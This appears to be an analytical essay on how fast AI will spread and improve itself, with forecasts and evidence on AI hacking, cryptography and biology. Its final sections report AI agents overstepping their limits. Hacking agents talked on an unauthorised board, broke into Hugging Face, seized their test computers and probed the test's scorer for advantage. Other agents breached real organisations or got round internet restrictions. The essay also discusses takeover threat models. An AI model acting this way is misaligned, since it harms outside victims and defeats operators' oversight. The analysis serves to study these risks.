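Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reports that progress has been most dramatic in software development, where many engineers now describe what they want in plain English. Programming suits AI unusually well because programmers already work on computers and can test the results. Mint also describes companies held back by messy data, privacy worries and the difficulty of redesigning how they work. Even an AI agent with access to all of a company's computer systems won't know about agreements that managers made only in conversation.

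Ball argues that competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, which is another reason to expect it to spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor point to forces that slow adoption, such as the malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation that discourage doctors from leaving their decisions to ChatGPT. These forces are strong in medicine but much weaker in war, where an army that waits for human approval may lose.

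AI can also help with its own adoption. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. If AI agents could do that job, a small firm that couldn't afford the engineers might get the same help for a few dollars.

Some habits that look stubborn can also disappear quickly. When GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick answers and "thinking", the use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. But AI can't pass laws or make a trade union accept new working practices. These objections are good reasons to expect faster change in offices and software, but weaker reasons to expect it in hospitals or air traffic control.

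### What would count against the theory

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Even a great advance by AI in mathematics would therefore be little evidence against it. Large numbers of users soon after a product's release would also be little evidence, because a couple of months is too short for people to change how they work. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", but someone who expects a sudden change in 2028 could accept that finding.

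Other observations would count heavily against the theory:

- Large, regulated organisations reorganise themselves around a new AI capability within a year or two of its release.
- Companies routinely let AI make important decisions without human checks, and courts, insurers and customers don't penalise them.
- AI improves itself, and rapid economic growth follows within a few years, despite the bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

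If one person caused an epidemic with AI's help, that would be evidence against relying on resilience, but not against the prediction that economic change will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept one part of their case without the other.

Defenders of the theory might dismiss every fast change as mere deployment and count every slow one as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to record when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, which could help prevent this by letting people measure the delay that follows. If agents reached that point in bookkeeping in 2027, it would count in the theory's favour if most firms were still keeping their books in much the same way in 2035, and against it if most had changed by 2029.

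## Whether AI can soon improve itself beyond human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is least likely to hold if AI learns to improve itself. A short calculation shows under what conditions this would speed up progress.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and improves only its software. The software's efficiency doubles when it can do the same work with half the computing power. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the company doubles its total research to date. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the company needs four times the total research to double efficiency.

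Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first one takes a year, the rest go like this:

| r | Years for each doubling | Result |
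|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | An explosion, because the total never passes about 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Steady progress |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | A slowdown |

Progress could be rapid at first even if it later slows. Suppose r is 0.5, but handing the research to AI immediately makes it ten times as fast. The first four doublings then take 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 years, so the software becomes 16 times as efficient in a year and a half. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to produce a superintelligence.

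### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI researchers also need chips for experiments, such as training a small model to see whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

If the number of AI researchers doubles but the supply of chips for experiments doesn't, the researchers will get less than twice as much done. Suppose they get 1.41 times as much done (the square root of 2). With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 0.79 times as long as the last if chips were plentiful, but 1.12 times as long if they were scarce. The shortage would make progress slow down instead of speeding up, as a low enough r would.

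More efficient software also reduces the computing power that some experiments need, but that helps little if researchers have to test their ideas on full-size models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software for training has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Some ideas may therefore work only with more computing power. Companies can buy more chips, but they also need data centres to house them, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

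AI might also be good at improving only part of the process. If half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can't improve, making the other half free would only double efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learnt to improve the remaining steps.

The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. A better AI model speeds up research only after the company has trained, tested and deployed it, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the process. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks other writers have neglected the delay. He shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the time for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

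Suppose r is 2 but every doubling takes an extra three months for training and testing. The first ten doublings then take 5.8 years instead of 3.3. After that, efficiency grows steadily, doubling about every three months, or about sixteenfold a year. Ord would not call this runaway growth, but a government trying to regulate it might not notice the difference.

### Thorstad and Chollet on diminishing returns

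David Thorstad, who questioned the longtermists' arithmetic, also doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips today as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

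The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If chips could have designed their own successors at that rate of return, progress would have exploded even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad's argument rules out an explosion only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

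François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that clever people achieve little without the tools, knowledge and colleagues their civilisation gives them, so greater intelligence alone would not be enough to design a cleverer mind. He also thinks science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view science has advanced at a roughly constant rate, partly because scientists have more to learn and more colleagues to coordinate with.

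This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks. But nobody has a unit for measuring scientific progress, so his claim that it has been constant is partly a judgement. AI systems doing research would also avoid some of the obstacles he describes, because a company can copy a trained model in minutes, while a new physicist needs about 20 years of education.

Neither argument gives a value of r for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, the borderline, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year in the recent past. They also list a newer estimate, which counts every kind of software improvement, that efficiency has been rising tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, r would be about 2.

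### What the tests show

If AI were already speeding up its own development, its abilities should be rising faster than before. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model fails half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had 5 hours 20 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent, but the trend was still steep.

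METR can no longer measure the best models this way. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing one person on a 200-hour task means paying for five weeks of work.

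Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, so harder tests can still measure progress after models master the easy ones. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress has therefore been fast but fairly steady, even though the companies kept adding staff and chips.

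The models of November 2026 don't clearly change this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. On a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis, Fable scored 65, Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. The top score on that index was 58 at the end of September, so it rose seven points in two months, but a point at the top of the index may not represent the same improvement as a point lower down.

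In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was under way, because models' scores on OpenAI's real research tasks, as he read them, had stayed flat. This is a strong objection to the claim that the explosion has begun, since those scores should be among the first to rise.

It is weaker against someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon, because a model could improve a great deal before its score rose much. Suppose a research task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes about 1 per cent of such tasks. At 90 per cent it finishes 12 per cent, and at 97 per cent it finishes 54 per cent.

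### What the companies say about their own research

AI companies have better data than anyone else, but they choose what to publish. A reputation for rapid progress helps them sell models and shares, and Anthropic listed its shares in November.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its average engineer was adding about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model may write 30 lines where a person would have written ten. Anthropic also tested whether Claude makes better research decisions than its human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for the 2025 models.

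In September Anthropic said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude had led. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go about a third faster. The gain would be smaller if people spent a lot of time checking Claude's work.

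OpenAI announced that month that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents had needed human help with over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

How OpenAI uses its computing power may be better evidence. In July it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments or served customers, so OpenAI presumably thinks the coding is worth it. But the share may have started very small, and OpenAI didn't report how large it had become.

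### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. Two of the nine work at METR and one works partly at Epoch.

They estimate that gaining one point on Epoch's index requires software to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient, which takes about 15 per cent more research effort if r is 1. So if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, each improvement supplies the extra research effort needed for the next, and progress accelerates without more staff or chips.

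They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI tools helped at all. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

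Even the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had been 19 per cent slower. In a METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ten points made the engineers 1.5 times as productive as they were originally, and the last six made them four times as productive. Each early point then raised productivity by about 4 per cent and each recent one by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

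The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and even the average of 9 per cent would exceed it. The finding is therefore reasonable as a best guess but not very reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that the return is probably rising and that self-sustaining acceleration could come soon.

They think it would probably come first in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics, which they call "narrow" abilities. AI could then get better at improving AI much faster than it got better at running a hospital. The narrow progress might or might not spread to other work. It could, for example, if AI discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from much less experience.

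### Mathematics as a preview

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A program like this can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. But as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, the program can't confirm that the statement is the famous problem. Volunteers therefore used two independent tools to compare the statement with the standard version. They also ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, since the same bug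 is unlikely to occur in all of them. Dozens of people have run the code themselves, so it hardly matters that Alpöge's employer had an obvious interest in the result.

Alpöge and Claude both did important work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands the proof, and the institute offering a $1 million prize for a proof hasn't decided whether to pay.

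Paul Christiano thinks AI research could speed up as mathematics has. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning did the same. He also expects large parts of AI development to soon become extremely hard for people to follow. They would then have to rely on AI to check AI, without anything as dependable as Lean, the software that verifies mathematical proofs.

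He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention. I think the biggest weakness in the comparison is that a computer can check a step in a proof almost at once, while a company may have to train a model for weeks to find out whether a new method works.

AI development now provides some direct evidence. According to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear right answers, mainly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. METR couldn't publish some of the underlying data, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

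If the estimate is right, AI has already nearly doubled the speed of some AI progress. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that further speedups will follow. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. In his interview with Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. One possible answer is that progress has so far sped up only in a narrow range of tasks.

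### How much of the disagreement is about words

Alexandr Wang's November warning was partly a reaction to Alpöge's proof. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that people's actions over the next year will matter greatly, and warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He offered no measurement to support this, and it isn't clear what being 1,000 times smarter would mean. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop.

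Christiano estimates a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI "much better than humans at almost everything" (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is lower because it is the chance that AI will actually take over, which it might not do even if it could.

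Christiano has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed in a fairly gradual takeoff, which makes his alarm more significant than that of someone who has always expected an intelligence explosion.

Other forecasters give dates for several different events. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports the view of Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* give the AI Futures Project's dates. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark of Anthropic. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of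 experts.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Turner, 2026 | Superintelligence | Could be a year to 18 months away |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, as reported in September 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 to 10 years |
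| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The two Metaculus forecasts show how much a definition can matter. Their predicted dates are four years apart, although both forecasts were recorded on the same day and similar numbers of people had answered each question. The question with the later date has stricter criteria, including a robot that can assemble a model car.

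The term "superintelligence" is just as flexible. Turner says AI is already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics. Max Tegmark told CBS News that AI smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count. People using these different standards could disagree for decades about whether superintelligence had arrived, even if they agreed about what every model could do.

Headlines add to the confusion by giving the earliest date somebody considers possible. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, a statement that even someone who put the chance of that at 5 per cent could agree with.

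But definitions don't explain the largest gap. Christiano's standard is roughly as demanding as the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts used, yet he sees a one in three chance of AI meeting it within a year, while their middle estimate is 2050. They answered in April and May, before the October advances in mathematics, so some may have changed their minds since. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, much of the gap probably reflects disagreement about how strong the feedback will be and how far it will spread beyond tasks that are easy to check.

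In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The experts said 20 per cent and the superforecasters 8 per cent. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who said that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if it did, progress would keep accelerating only if the feedback from better AI to faster AI research were strong enough.

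### The experiment that would settle most

The most useful thing to measure is how much more AI research gets done when researchers have a better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this the hardest part of their calculation to measure and would like companies to run randomised trials.

A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model five points lower on Epoch's index, and give every team the same number of chips. After a few months, it would compare how much each group had improved the efficiency of its software. Independent evaluators would need to check the scoring, and the company would need to repeat the trial with later models because the strength of the feedback is changing.

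If r is 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if the teams with the better model got slightly more than twice as much done. If r is 2, about 1.4 times as much would be enough. A result of 1.2 would therefore mean the feedback was too weak on either estimate, and a result of 3 would mean it was strong enough on both. Between 1.4 and 2.2, the answer would depend on r. Companies could help researchers estimate r more precisely by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

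Such a trial would be expensive, and a company in a close race won't want to keep its best model from half its researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would at least show whether the people closest to the work think a shortage of chips is slowing progress.

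## What AI systems have done so far in hacking, biology and acting without permission

When Hendrycks and Mitre made the security case in early 2025, they had to rely mostly on what AI might do later. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and American officials were telling the operators of military and intelligence networks to replace their encryption faster. The evidence on biological weapons had grown much more slowly.

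### Attacks on imitation networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds imitation company networks and lets AI agents attack them. One test, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need to finish it range from 14 to 20 hours.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI's researchers compared seven models released over 18 months. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o completed 1.7 attack steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget tenfold, which an attacker can do with money alone, improved results by up to 59 per cent. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

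Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The imitation network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one, because no defenders were watching it and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that AI can take over a poorly defended network without human help, but not that it could take over a bank's or an army's. Plenty of small firms, though, are probably no better defended than AISI's imitation company.

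OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Seven months earlier, as a precaution, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below.

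The label is OpenAI's own judgement, but the company restricted Astra because of it. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

### Old flaws in software that everybody uses

AI has also affected people outside tests. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter dated 17 November that asked the director of national intelligence to organise a national defence against AI-enabled attacks. According to the letter, in October AI found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites. Governments and companies took their sites offline while they installed the fixes.

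Major American banks had also found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. Sometimes a bank couldn't tell whether the customer had sent the agent, perhaps to pay a bill, or whether a thief had. The letter also cites a wave of data breaches in Japan, but gives no evidence of how much AI contributed.

According to the letter, an organisation can need weeks or months to test and install a fix across connected systems, which gives attackers time. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, thinks defenders will win in the end because the stock of old flaws is finite and AI will eventually find them all. He predicts "two years of pretty scary disclosures" first (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). His argument works for old software but is weaker for new software, because companies keep writing more of it, increasingly with AI.

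### What the cryptography warning says

Websites, banks and messaging apps use public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening to everything they send. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer would break the two most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has built one yet. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum methods, most of which rely on problems about lattices, or grids of points in many dimensions.

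On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that AI developers in the United States had told the government about findings that weaken some of the cryptography in use today. The agencies added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement, published on the NSA's website, doesn't identify the cryptography, the discoveries or the companies.

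The warning apparently did not refer to the work Anthropic had published two days earlier, though many readers assumed it did. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery. Officials or AI developers had briefed Prince's company, and Prince also said the two matters were separate.

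| Finding | What it affects | Does it break anything in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a cut-down version of the AES cipher | No |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, at sizes far larger than anybody uses | No |
| The discovery behind the 2 December warning | Undisclosed | Officials say it affects the security of some methods in use; nobody has published a break |

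Anthropic's November result is an algorithm for quantum computers found by its unreleased Claude models. In the company's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic says the algorithm beats earlier methods only when encryption keys are much larger than those in real use. At real sizes, it says, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. A panel of 21 independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports their estimate that the number of operations needed to break today's encryption this way would have at least 302 digits.

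The result still matters a little, because cryptographers trust a method partly when clever people have tried for years to break it and failed. The panel expects somebody to improve the attack. Anthropic says it now has less long-term confidence in the highly regular lattices behind both standards, though three companion papers raised its confidence in less regular ones, which are slower to use.

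The undisclosed discovery is harder to judge. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from changes in the NSA's advice that somebody has broken or greatly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic. This is an informed guess by a cryptography engineer. He thinks RSA might be safe for now, whereas Prince tells people to assume that both RSA and the curves are affected. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, replies that broken 256-bit curves remain a hypothesis and that the warning doesn't justify panic. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that other experts said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

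The NSA's notice uses stronger language than the joint statement. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the notice's description of the discoveries, together with quantum computers, as a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be right, because a method can become much weaker and still be too strong for nearly anyone to break.

Reversing a 256-bit elliptic curve by the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a discovery reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would need two weeks. A government with such a machine could then read a rival's most important messages, one key at a time, but an ordinary thief without one still couldn't empty anybody's bank account. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody outside a small group knows how large the real reduction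 is, if there is one.

Secrets that must be kept for years are the most exposed. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a spy copied a diplomat's encrypted messages in 2026, adopting new encryption in 2027 would not protect those copies.

Cloudflare has moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. Moving the deadline costs money, so it is better evidence than Prince's posts are that he takes the briefing seriously. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell by as much as 14 per cent the day after the warning, but this shows only that investors were frightened.

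Who made the discovery matters for the security case. The companies told the government, which warned everybody else. A state that found the same thing might have kept it secret and read its rivals' messages for years, a fair example of the "wonder weapon" on RAND's list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point that some future discoveries could be terrifying if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead.

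### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best test so far of RAND's "malicious mentor" problem, in which AI coaches beginners in making weapons. In a randomised trial between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

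Of the beginners with access to AI, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Although the models did very well on written biology tests, they had not made beginners competent at laboratory work in one summer.

But AI may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that even a doubling of the completion rate would probably not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. In the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible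 range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Beginners in a laboratory fail for many reasons, such as contaminating a sample or misjudging when cells are ready. A model that can diagnose such mistakes from a description or a photograph might help them far more than one that recites instructions. The models of 2026 are much better at long technical tasks, but nobody knows how much that improvement helps beginners do laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model.

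Trained people are a separate concern, because they already have the skills the novices lacked. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the actors in question could already have hired a biologist.

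### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, according to a report the non-profit METR published on 26 August.

Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the AI agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also ended up in control of the computers running their own test, according to the introduction to Paul Christiano's lectures in Christiano and Wiblin.

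METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their training had rewarded high scores, so information about the scorer was valuable to them. However, METR called its investigation brief, and a model's messages aren't a perfect guide to why it acts.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

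The agents were talking to one another, so the incident may be closer to one decision to break the rules that spread than to 700 separate decisions. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such an attack by itself, a company that tested one agent at a time would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one would start an attack is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and the others might then join in.

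### Other agents that went too far

Anthropic had this problem too. On 30 July it disclosed that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April. Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

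AISI has tried to measure this behaviour under controlled conditions. In late September it reported tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on outside targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

That is a large increase, but it could reflect more willingness to attempt the attack, more skill at it, or both. The figures would look the same if both models attempted it equally often and Astra succeeded more often. The distinction matters little to a victim but a good deal to anyone predicting what the next model will do, because more training in following instructions might reduce attempts, while nothing in ordinary development makes models less skilful.

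### A rehearsal for takeover, or a badly run test?

Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, gave three lectures in November 2026 arguing that people are in an escalating conflict with the AI systems they build. He expects it to get worse if developers carry on as they are. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and even the US president is as powerless to stop them as you or I would be to stop the US military.

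According to the introduction to the lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents communicated without permission, cooperated on a large scale, broke into somebody else's systems and gained control of the computers meant to contain them. But they didn't treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

Christiano says that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he expects people to take more care. But he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He places much of it within the next three years and sees some danger within six to twelve months. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so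 his number, like Tegmark's estimate of the Compton constant, is a judgement.

On the opposing reading, these were ordinary security failures. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI gave a hacking test to agents trained to hack, failed to isolate them and took a week to work out what they had done. This reading implies that companies should secure their tests before worrying about the agents' long-term plans. METR's account of the motive fits this view well, because an agent that is curious about its scorer has no obvious reason to seek control of a government.

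I think the ordinary reading explains more of what happened in July, but Christiano has the better argument about why that isn't very reassuring. The two missing elements would have made the attack an attempt at takeover, so "almost the same course" understates the difference. A student who picks the lock on an examiner's office may use the same methods as a spy, but only to get a better mark.

Yet Christiano's argument doesn't require agents to start out with the goal of ruling. An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to get round anyone who would lower it, and the July agents had already got round the barriers between them. If a more capable agent learnt that its operators would stop the test if they discovered the cheating, it might treat them as another barrier. The first missing element could then appear without any change in the agent's goal. The second is a bigger step, because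 most scores don't require control of a country, and an agent that could change its own score undetected would have little reason to seek such control.

Christiano argues in his second lecture that AI would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. The incidents of 2026 tested only hacking. Seven hundred agents broke into a software company, which is far short of defeating an army.

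### What each reading predicts

The two sides can both explain July, so later events will have to separate them.

| What to watch | If the conflict is escalating | If these are ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with proper isolation and monitoring | More capable agents keep getting out | Escapes become rare |
| Agents that have already got their score | Some keep their access or gather resources for later | They stop |
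| People who try to intervene | Agents increasingly deceive or obstruct them | Agents seldom act against them |
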